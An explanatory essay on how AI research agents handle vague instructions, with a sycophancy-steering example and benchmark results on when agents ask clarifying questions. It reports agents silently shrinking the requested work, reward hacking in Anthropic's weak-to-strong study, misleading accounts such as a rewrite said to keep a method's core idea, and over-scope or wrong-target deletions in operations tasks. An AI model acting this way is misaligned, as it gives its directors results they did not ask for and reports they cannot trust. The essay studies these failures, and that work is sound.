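# Underspecified research instructions and proxy substitution by AI agents

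## What a research instruction leaves open, and what counts as a substitution

A research agent is a language model that carries out experiments. It plans the work, writes and runs code, reads the output and writes a report, over many steps and without a person involved in each one. The director is the person who sets the question and judges the result. Directors often write only a sentence or two of instruction, which rarely specifies a single experiment, so the agent has to decide the rest. Sometimes the agent runs an easier or more convenient experiment than the one the director asked for or meant, without authorisation. This is called proxy substitution, and the director may never learn of it from the report.

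Laboratories already delegate long stretches of work in this way. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on one AI alignment problem for five days, 800 hours in total. The researchers gave each copy a deliberately vague starting point. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 scientific papers, nearly all from US national laboratories, with a direction for follow-up work on each. The 135 attempts took about 1,943 hours, or just over 14 hours each. Each agent paired a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, its files and the loop that keeps it running. The full record of a run (messages, commands, code, logs and outputs) is its trajectory, and for one of the nine agents the median trajectory had 4,409 steps. Most directors will read only the report.

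### One instruction, 729 experiments

Suppose a director types "test whether steering vectors reduce sycophancy better than prompting". Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it writes, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Prompting tells the model in words how to behave. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, write the steered activation as h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation at one layer of the network, v is the vector and α sets the strength and sign of the push. One standard recipe for v subtracts the average activation on honest answers from the average on sycophantic ones, so a negative α pushes the model away from sycophancy.

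*Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes researchers who name a complete statistical design and supply files with it, and also a researcher who might ask an agent to "find me something interesting". The steering instruction falls between these requests. It names two methods and a direction of comparison, but falls well short of a specification, a written statement of the question, data, comparison, measure, scale, stopping rule and deliverables. It is underspecified because several different experiments would satisfy its wording, and the director would not accept all of them.

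Six of the open choices, with three plausible options for each, look like this:

| Choice | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
| Test questions | TruthfulQA | MMLU | TriviaQA |
| What counts as sycophancy | giving up a correct answer when the user objects | accepting a wrong answer the user states at the outset | praising the user's wrong answer |
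| Prompt to compare against | one line | a short paragraph | a prompt with worked examples, tuned on separate questions |
| Metric | share of cases that show the behaviour | accuracy of the final answer | how much likelier the model makes the agreeing answer than the honest one |
| Sample size | 50 questions | 200 | 800 |

Three options at each of six points give 3⁶ = 729 experiments. The agent also has to decide which side effects to check for and when to stop, and three options for each of those bring the total to 6,561. This list still omits which layer to steer at and how strongly, a choice that remains "largely heuristic" according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). A longer list would still be incomplete. In *ForkSCOPE* (2026), researchers sorted 1,120 items from agents' analyses into a fixed scheme of known choices, and about a third fell outside it.

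Many of the 729 experiments would presumably agree with one another. The published work on this very comparison suggests that a good number would not. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two small models factual questions, objected politely to the answers, and recorded what the models said next. They tried this with no intervention, with a system prompt, and with steering applied to selected attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words). Prompting was the baseline, that is, the existing method against which one judges a new one. These are their results for Llama 3.2, in per cent:

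| Metric and test questions | No intervention | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that flip, TruthfulQA (lower is better) | 51.7 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Accuracy after the objection, TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 37.2 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Correct answers that flip, ARC (lower is better) | 53.4 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers that flip, MMLU (lower is better) | 63.9 | 58.3 | 58.8 |

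An agent that reported only the top row would show steering clearly ahead, by 12.5 percentage points. On accuracy after the objection, with the same model and questions, steering leads by about one point. The two metrics differ because the prompt also improved the model's first answers (58.5% correct, against 51.2% under steering), so the prompted model had more correct answers to lose. On MMLU, the prompt does slightly better. With Gemma 3 instead of Llama, the prompt left the flip rate on TruthfulQA unchanged at 40.7%, while steering reduced it to 34.4%.

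The strength of the baseline matters at least as much. Genadi and colleagues used a single three-sentence prompt that instructed the model to be objective and truthful and not to agree blindly. For steering, they searched over the number of attention heads and the steering strength. Their main question was where in the network steering works best, and one plain prompt is a reasonable point of reference for that. A director deciding whether to steer or to prompt needs a comparison with a stronger prompt. If an agent tunes the steering vector and compares it with one untuned line of text, it has tested whether a tuned method beats an untuned one, which is a much weaker question than the director's. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists a similar choice among those that can bias a result, namely giving one condition a bigger budget of tokens, turns or time than another.

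Studies of behaviours other than sycophancy give conflicting results on whether prompting or steering works better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that prompting outperforms steering overall, and by more when the prompt includes examples, though steering can match or beat prompting on the coarsest targets. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best steering variant beats prompting on all three models tested. An agent therefore has no settled answer to check its result against.

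The word "sycophancy" also leaves open what to measure, and researchers have operationalised it, or made it measurable, in many ways. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. In one of the paper's examples, SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model flatters the self-image of people who ask for advice, ranks Gemini as the least. One also can't assume that a remedy for one behaviour will work on another, since Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, could turn sycophantic agreement up or down without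 changing sycophantic praise.

Even a choice that looks clerical can change a measurement by more than the effect being studied. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, graded the same transcripts twice, once with a string search for the correct answer and once with a language model as judge. The string search missed many reversals, because a model that writes "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" has still written the correct answer, "Mars". Using the judge raised the measured rate of giving way by about 18 points for one model and 24 for the other. Both figures exceed the gap between steering and prompting in the top row of the table above.

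The same problem arises outside steering and among human researchers. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) write in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that "a scientific question rarely determines a unique analysis", and studies that give many human teams the same data have shown this for years. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran this kind of experiment with AI agents. They specified the dataset, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, which is far more than the steering instruction specifies. On a question about television news and political views, runs that passed an automated audit still differed in the direction of the effect they found. Some of that variation came from the different models and personas the researchers assigned, but these could affect the results only through choices the task left open.

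### Four things an agent can do with an instruction

Not all of these choices are substitutions. An agent that picks Llama 3.2 and TruthfulQA is filling a gap, because the director named no model or questions and someone has to choose them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) points out that many empirical questions have no uniquely best specification. Gap-filling becomes substitution when the agent chooses something easier that the director would not have accepted, such as the one-line prompt. This standard is hard to apply because directors often haven't thought about the matter. A workable version is to ask what they would have said before any result existed, since people will accept a lot once they have seen a result they like.

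Departing from the instruction is a clearer case. The director asked for a comparison with prompting, so an agent that compares the steered model only with the unsteered model has not followed the instruction under any reading. Lee and colleagues observed this kind of departure in their trajectories and call it self-directed scope reduction, in which the agent replaces required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective, without authorisation. Agents can also depart from instructions for reasons other than convenience. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that could no longer effectively use explicit instructions after compaction, the step in which a harness condenses the earlier part of a long run to make room. The prompting comparison is missing in either case, but the remedy would differ.

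Reward hacking means raising the score by means that defeat its purpose. In the steering example, an agent might slip the correct answer into the steered model's input. The model would then keep its answer on nearly every question, and the flip rate would drop towards zero and no longer measure the effect of steering. Two real cases come from Anthropic's agents, whose task was to get a strong model to learn from a weaker model's teaching. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. In another task, the strong model had to judge whether programs were correct, and an agent ran the programs on tests and copied the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified both entries.

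False reporting is a fault in the report, however good the experiment was. For example, an agent might write that it tested three models when the logs contain runs for only one. Lee and colleagues grade this separately from scientific quality, using an integrity rubric that includes whether the numbers in a paper can be traced to the logs.

The four can occur together. An agent may drop two of the three models the director asked for, which is a departure, and then write as if it had run them, which is a false report. It is useful to distinguish them because they need different checks. Someone has to compare the report with the code and logs to catch a false report or a hacked score. A badly filled gap can pass that comparison, since the code does what the report describes and every number is real.

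### Silent and disclosed substitution

A substitution is silent when the agent's report does not state it. For example, an agent might compare steering with a weak prompt and report that "steering reduced sycophancy more than prompting did." That sentence may be true of the runs, even though only the code file shows how weak the prompt was. Silent substitution therefore differs from false reporting, which requires an untrue statement. If the agent instead wrote "Steering reduced sycophancy more than a single one-line prompt, which we did not tune," the director would know to ask for a comparison with a tuned prompt.

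Disclosing a substitution doesn't make it permissible. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol, after substantial attempts to improve its method, acknowledged that the method missed a required efficiency target and did worse than hoped on all three of the new materials it had to transfer to. It then wrote the paper around those results. They class this as insufficient backtracking because the agent stopped pursuing an objective that the task specified. The director received an honest account but not the requested experiment. A caveat is also far more useful beside the headline number than in an appendix.

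### When simplifying is good research

Researchers routinely replace hard questions with easier ones, and they are right to. Solving a simpler subproblem first is a standard technique, and much of experimental science relies on proxies, which are tasks, comparisons or measures that stand in for the ones people care about. In Anthropic's study, the weak teacher stands in for humans and the strong pupil for future AI systems that humans may struggle to supervise. The metric is the share of the performance gap between the two that the pupil recovers. The agents reached 0.97, while two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Anthropic stated the proxy openly and then tested how well the result generalized. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and gave no statistically significant improvement on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

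Small experiments are legitimate for the same reason. Left to plan their own work, Anthropic's agents designed small tests of an idea before committing to larger ones, as a sensible human would. Aamir and Bin Adil show why the larger tests have to follow. In their 50-question pilot, the model dropped a correct answer without giving another in 5 of 24 episodes with one style of objection, and in 0 of 72 with the other three styles. The pattern was statistically significant and had a plausible explanation, but it disappeared with about four times as much data.

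An agent working on the steering question could reasonably start with 50 questions, one small model and a one-line prompt, to check whether the code runs and the vector has any effect. It commits a substitution if it stops there and presents the result as the answer to what the director asked. The same pilot is not a substitution if the agent goes on to run the harder experiment or says plainly that it has not.

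A more awkward case is an agent that argues for the easier question. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, warn of a streetlight effect, in which agents choose questions because they are easy to investigate and then justify them as important. An agent might write that the comparison with prompting matters little and that the interesting issue is which layer to steer. It could be right, and Lee and colleagues grant that reductions in scope "can be reasonable in research". But the choice of question belongs to the director, so the agent should propose the change before spending the budget on it.

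## How agents fill gaps: guessing instead of asking

An agent that receives the steering instruction could ask before starting which prompt the director wants as the baseline. Researchers have measured how often agents ask such questions, mostly in software, office work and data analysis, and found that many seldom do unless their prompt encourages it.

An agent reading an underspecified instruction may or may not notice that something is missing. If it notices, it can ask the director or assume an answer. If it assumes an answer, it builds on that assumption, and each further action makes the assumption harder to undo. Researchers can study this behavior by removing part of a complete task description and comparing how agents handle the two versions. They know what a director would have answered because they have the complete version.

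### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on 500 issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes in open-source Python projects. Human annotators had already judged each issue complete enough to solve, and GPT-4o then wrote a shorter, vaguer version of each. An agent received one of the two versions at random and could ask questions. The researchers recorded whether it asked any in its first three turns. An agent that always asks or never asks would score 50%, and one that asks only about the vague issues would score 100%.

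When the prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74% and the other five models scored between 48% and 69%. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 89% but Deepseek-v2 fell from 69% to 51%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three wordings, although it solves fully specified issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Evidently, a model can be good at a task and still not point out that the task description is incomplete.

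These gaps should have been easy to see, since GPT-4o had stripped out code and error messages. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled procedure on longer tasks. A language model picks out the important pieces of a task description and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and background context. It then removes one or two of them, and agents attempt the shortened task several times. The missing information was critical if the agents always fail, whereas reliable success means they could work it out for themselves. The benchmark has 285 shortened tasks.

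The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash on versions that replaced a detail with vague words instead of deleting it. Vague wording could be especially damaging because a phrase such as "the file" often led the agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion gave it a better chance of noticing the gap. Research instructions probably resemble the vague version more than the deleted one. In the steering instruction, for example, the word "prompting" appears where the baseline should be, so the baseline can seem to be specified already.

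### Guessing the target and the metric

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to research among the studies that remove information on purpose. Its tasks come from data-science competitions, in which the agent receives a table of data, trains a model on it and submits predictions for new cases. The researchers hid either which quantity to predict (51 tasks) or which metric would be used to score the predictions (61 tasks). Both choices also arise in experiments, where someone has to decide what to measure and what counts as a good result.

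One task is to forecast hourly bicycle rentals, and the original instruction asks the agent to predict a column named "count". In the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a decoy column named "val_2", gave the remaining columns neutral names, and asked only for a prediction of the "value". The decoy contains the same values as the real target, but assigned to rows in a different order based on other columns in the table. The researchers then added noise until a standard model could predict the two columns about equally well. For 44 of the 51 tasks, the relevant scores for the two columns were within 0.10 of each other. None of six methods for telling the columns apart, some of which used frontier models, beat chance by a statistically reliable margin. An agent therefore had no dependable way to find the right column except to ask.

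Five models attempted each task in the same harness, with no channel for questions but full freedom to state their assumptions in the final answer. A language model then read the trajectories and final answers to see whether each agent had acknowledged the gap. These are the results for the hidden target, in per cent of runs:

| Model | Predicted the intended target | Predicted another target | Trajectory names the gap outright | Trajectory hints at it | Final answer invites correction |
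|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 43 | 64 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47 | 47 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 59 | 2 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 39 | 42 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 63 | 30 | 28 | 4 |

A random guess between two columns is wrong half the time, so the error rates follow largely from the design. The last three columns of the table are more informative. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly wrote that the target was unclear in 64% of its trajectories, but none of its final answers told the reader that the choice was open to correction. It made an assumption and left it out of the final answer, which is the part a director reads.

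Stoisser and colleagues call all of these commitments silent, a slightly broader use of the word than ours. Three quarters of Gemini 3 Flash's final answers named the column it had predicted but didn't present the choice as an assumption. A director who knew the data well might catch the mistake from the column name. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't name the column in 88% of its answers.

In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash assumed that the two unexplained columns were counts of casual and registered riders, and predicted their sum. Those columns do exist in the original data, and the agent had apparently recognised the dataset despite the neutral names. The guess was wrong, but the file of predictions was valid. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.937 with the complete instruction, 0.692 with the incomplete one, and 0.937 again when it could ask questions.

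The hidden metric was much harder to notice. In one of these tasks, the agent has to say whether aerial photographs contain a cactus. The original instruction names the metric, the area under the ROC curve, which rewards ranking the photographs correctly from least to most likely to contain one. The edited instruction mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". When the metric was missing, four of the five models never acknowledged the gap, and Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it in 9% of its trajectories. No model invited correction in any final answer.

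Guessing lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score in a task that involved predicting which requests for free pizza succeed. The hidden metric was again the ROC curve, but the agent submitted yes-or-no answers, which discard most of the ranking. It scored 0.340, compared with 0.589 when it had the complete instruction and 0.609 after it asked. Yes-or-no answers would have been sensible if the metric had been accuracy.

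Stoisser and colleagues report silent failures in 16–62% of the runs with a hidden metric. Agents pursued a plausible wrong metric in only 5–18% of runs. In the rest of the failures, they made no real attempt, for example copying the sample file or predicting a constant. Allowing agents to ask questions hardly changed how often the two models with the most failures of this second kind gave up. The rate fell from 49% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Nano and stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The missing metric was therefore probably not the main reason those two models gave up.

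Hiding the target lowered the average score by 0.10 to 0.29, depending on the model, and hiding the metric lowered it by 0.04 to 0.09. Agents regained much of the loss when they could ask one question of under 50 words to a language model that knew the answer. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 0.61 with the target stated, 0.32 with it hidden, and 0.52 when it could ask a question.

The researchers describe the benchmark as a diagnostic and warn that its rates don't show how often agents make such errors in ordinary work. Real datasets seldom contain a deliberately planted decoy, and real instructions tend to have several gaps at once. The two columns in the target tasks are also about equally hard to predict, so the benchmark measures guessing but not whether agents favor an easier experiment.

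### Asking too much or too little

Agents that can ask still have to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Stoisser and colleagues tried two wordings. The permissive one said that the agent could ask one question or none. The conservative one told it to ask only if it could not solve the task from the materials, and warned that unnecessary questions would count against it. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model asked, first with the metric missing and then with a complete instruction:

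| Model | Permissive, metric missing | Permissive, complete | Conservative, metric missing | Conservative, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 95 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79 | 87 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 33 | 70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 87 | 0 | 0 |

For four of the five models, the wording of the prompt affected whether they asked questions far more than missing information did. Many of the needless questions were about style, including 88% of those Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on complete instructions in the tasks about the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. Under the conservative wording, it asked about 70% of missing metrics and 94% of missing targets, and it never asked a question when the task was complete. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no model was well calibrated on both kinds of gap, which is strictly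 true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies operations tasks where a wrong guess can destroy something. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions that vary how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. An agent makes a wrong-target error when it acts on something other than the intended object, and an over-scope error when it does more than the task needs, such as running a broader deletion.

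The researchers ran five pairings of model and harness with all confirmation steps switched off. Agents made at least one of these errors in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. How precisely the instruction identified the object mattered most. When it named a unique object, 67.9% of actions were correct and went no further than necessary. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, like "the old one", 8.6% of actions did both, and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, lowering the share of safe actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were barely more cautious when the stakes were high, acting in 64.0% of the high-damage versions and 65.5% of the low-damage ones.

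Agents asked more often as the object became less certain, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object raises an obvious question ("which branch?"), while a vague intention leaves the agent with nothing specific to ask about. The gaps in research instructions tend to be in words like "better" and "sycophancy", so if this explanation is right, an agent may well ask which model to test but never ask what the director means by "better".

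Asking can improve results substantially. In a separate experiment in *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a prompt that required agents to question a simulated user about vague issues. For the model that benefited most, this improved results by 74% relative to no interaction. The simulated user, GPT-4o, had the complete issue and information about which files needed changing. With this interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on complete issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

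Pu and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask questions. In one test, they selected 100 tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve in at least one of three attempts when given the full description. When the researchers removed information, it solved 47 of them without asking questions and 78 when it could ask. In a set of software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and solved 22 more tasks out of 100 than it did without questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

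### Which questions to ask, and when

A good question is about something that affects the result and that the director can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied both conditions on software issues. Removing information cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among the factors that contributed to it. Error messages and other details of the failure scored highest, at 0.183, followed by guidance on how to make the change, at 0.098. Software version and environment details also scored comparatively high, while a description of the correct behaviour scored lower, at 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

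For the other condition, the researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to concern behaviour a user could observe, while unanswerable ones concerned things like a program's internal state. The researchers then trained a small model, Clariti, with rewards for relevant and answerable questions. The agent solved 36.8% of the vague issues whether Clariti or GPT-5 asked the questions, but Clariti asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Asking more questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse.

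In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models asked few questions because they explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. A research agent could do the same. It shouldn't ask the director which layer to use for the steering vector, because it can find a workable one by experiment. It should ask whether the director cares about flattery or about abandoned correct answers, because it can't learn that by experiment.

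The timing of an answer matters as well. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the shortened tasks from *LHAW* and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. They start from a simple bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the benefit of learning the missing information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to then that depended on it. If nearly everything an agent has done rests on a wrong goal, the right goal can no longer help much. Inputs, such as the location of a file, affect fewer actions, and the agent may find them by itself. The table gives the proportion of tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts:

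| When the agent learned the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had received none, but their detailed figures show less harm. Late information about the goal made almost no difference, and only very late information about inputs did clear harm. In a set of software tasks, supplying a missing constraint still helped at 90% of the run (0.68, against 0.56 without it).

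The researchers also let three models choose when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was missing, both models that asked did so after most of the value was gone. The tool-use tasks behind the table took only 6 to 20 actions, so one can't apply these percentages to a run with thousands of steps. The bound still applies to such runs, though. If a 14-hour experiment is built around the wrong comparison, little of the work can be saved at hour seven.

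### Whether human analysts do better

People also fill the gaps in a loose question differently. In the best-known demonstration, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). According to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), later studies of this type attribute many of the differences to how analysts prepare and clean the data, which is rarely specified in a hypothesis.

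AI agents produce a similar spread. Bertran and colleagues ran agents built on four models and gave each agent up to an hour to clean the data, choose the variables and method, and state whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE*, the agents' effect sizes, p-values and conclusions varied about as much as those in the human studies. 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review, so careless work can't account for most of the variation.

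*When AI Analysts Disagree* shows that the interpretation of one word can reverse a finding. 150 agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet and 50 running Claude Opus, analysed the same New York Stock Exchange trading records. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both are ordinary meanings of "volume". For some hypotheses, a single choice of this kind explained up to 95% of the variation between agents.

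The choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, the extent to which past price changes predict later ones, while every Opus agent used variance ratios, another standard measure. A director who ran Opus 50 times would see complete agreement on the method and might conclude that there was no choice to make. The agents mostly made choices similar to those of human researchers, but they never used some of the options that humans proposed. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, which found that results can differ even between runs with identical settings, recommends many runs and models from at least two providers. Its tests covered code written in a single attempt, and agents that can check and revise their work may behave differently.

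Prior beliefs influence the conclusions of both human researchers and AI agents. Miao and colleagues describe a study in which researchers who opposed immigration tended to find that it weakens public support for the welfare state, while researchers who favoured it tended to find the opposite in the same survey data. When Miao and colleagues assigned opposing beliefs to AI agents, the agents also reached different and often contradictory conclusions on questions in politics, public health, psychology and biology.

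On this evidence, human analysts vary about as much as agents do in how they fill gaps. But these studies were designed to collect independent answers, so they provide little evidence about whether people would have asked for clarification. A research assistant who works near the director can ask what the director meant, and will often know from earlier projects what the director accepts as a fair comparison. None of the studies above gave human assistants and agents the same vague research instruction and counted their questions, though that would be useful.

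### Why agents assume

The most common explanation for guessing is that models learn from self-contained tasks. Stoisser and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks for data-science agents state what to predict and how to score it. The software issues in *Ambig-SWE* come from a collection whose makers had removed underspecified issues. If training tasks are similar, a model gets much more practice at finishing tasks than at asking questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues blame training practices for the behaviour they saw, and Ji and colleagues argue that rewards for completion favour action over restraint. Both claims are plausible, but neither group tested its claim by training a model. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model, one only on complete tasks and the other on a mixture of complete and incomplete ones, and comparing how often each asks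 for clarification.

A related explanation is that asking earns no reward. Clariti shows that rewards can teach a model to ask better questions, but it asked about every issue, so its training doesn't show whether rewards affect the decision to ask. *Ambig-DS* gives indirect support. Under its conservative prompt, which warned that unnecessary questions would count against the model, GPT-5.4 went from asking about every missing metric to asking about none. Agents evidently respond to a stated penalty, but whether the absence of a reward in training makes them similarly reluctant to ask remains untested.

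Agents may also guess because they expect nobody to answer. Pu and colleagues varied a note about the user in Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt and counted the model's questions over 300 runs. The model asked 266 questions when the note described a user waiting to answer, 186 when there was no note, and 124 when the note described a busy executive. Asking also improved results least with the executive. The harness may matter for a similar reason. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they did not test that feature separately.

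The lack of a way to ask questions can't fully explain why agents guess, since Gulati and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a working tool for asking them and it never used it. It also doesn't explain why agents leave their assumptions out of the final answer, since a sentence such as "I assumed you meant val_1" is easy to add and needs no reply.

The remedy probably depends on whether the agent failed to notice the gap or noticed it but didn't report it. Gemini 3 Flash often noted in its trajectory that the target was missing, so a harness that made it list its assumptions in the report might alert the director to many of them. This might not work for the missing metric, because no model named that gap outright in any trajectory, and an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't recognised as one.

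## Smaller experiments and easier questions

An agent can correctly identify what the director wants and still do less. In the cases of scope reduction that researchers have traced in detail, the agent starts the requested work and then runs into an obstacle, such as a crash or a training run that would take days. It writes a smaller version to get past the obstacle. The smaller version works, and the agent builds the rest of the project on it without returning to the full version.

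Suppose the director of the steering study asks for results on three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The large model runs out of memory, so the agent switches to one with 3 billion parameters to check that the code works. The code works, the result looks good, and the agent starts writing. The director will get an answer about small models only, even though the agent never decided to answer an easier question. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so someone reviewing the trajectory needs to check whether the agent ever returned to the large model.

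### A planner that disappeared

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at the AI lab Lossfunk to produce machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the output, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth resulted in a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

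One of the failed projects involved world models, neural networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. The agent was meant to combine a world model with a tree search, which plans by looking ahead through branching sequences of actions. It would train the two together so that the world model would learn from planning errors which predictions mattered most.

The agent tried to build this, but the search could handle only one situation at a time and the training loop supplied them in batches, which made the computation extremely slow. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. The agent then rewrote the training script around an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. It wrote that the new script preserved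 the project's core idea of joint training "while being vastly more efficient". The new script kept some joint training but dropped the tree search, which was half of the proposed combination.

Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. They observed that the coding agent often treated a long running time as an error and fixed it with a different implementation. A slow run may need a longer time limit or a way to save progress and resume, neither of which changes the experiment. An agent that treats slowness as a bug will tend to look for code that finishes, and simpler methods usually finish sooner.

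The plan was partly at fault. It set a search depth of 50,000 and recommended the experiment for six hours on one GPU, which was infeasible. A researcher consulted beforehand had warned about how much computation it would need. The test environment was also so easy that both the new method and the baseline had catastrophe rates of about zero, so the experiment couldn't have shown which was better. The plan had to change, and a human assistant might well have proposed the same simplification. But the agent should have reported that the plan could not work as written instead of making the change itself.

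The other two failures were similar. In a project on the cooperative card game Hanabi, the agent had to fit a complex method into a single file, and in two runs it produced a simplified version. A comment in one version described the code as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation". In the third project, after an error in reproducing an existing method, the agent made a series of simplifications when it should have looked for the cause.

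In the Lossfunk system, a separate agent caught the missing planner when it compared the output with the hypothesis. It noted that the method's name no longer matched the algorithm and asked for the change to be documented. So an agent can detect another agent's substitution when it has a written plan to compare the code with. Four projects are too few to show how often such drift occurs, and Trehan and Chopra observed it without counting cases. The 2025 models they used and the time limits may both have made the problem worse.

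### Six days and an easier question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave newer agents much more room. Its researchers devised a "shadow evaluation", in which they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and ask that paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

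They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The research question in one was how the personas of language models are structured and how far they can be controlled. The task in the other was to build a detector of distribution shift for tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. Distribution shift occurs when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for GPUs, and access to the web.

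The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the distribution-shift paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They did not object to the agents' initial hypotheses, which both said resembled their own early approaches, and they were impressed by the literature reviews. The problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses.

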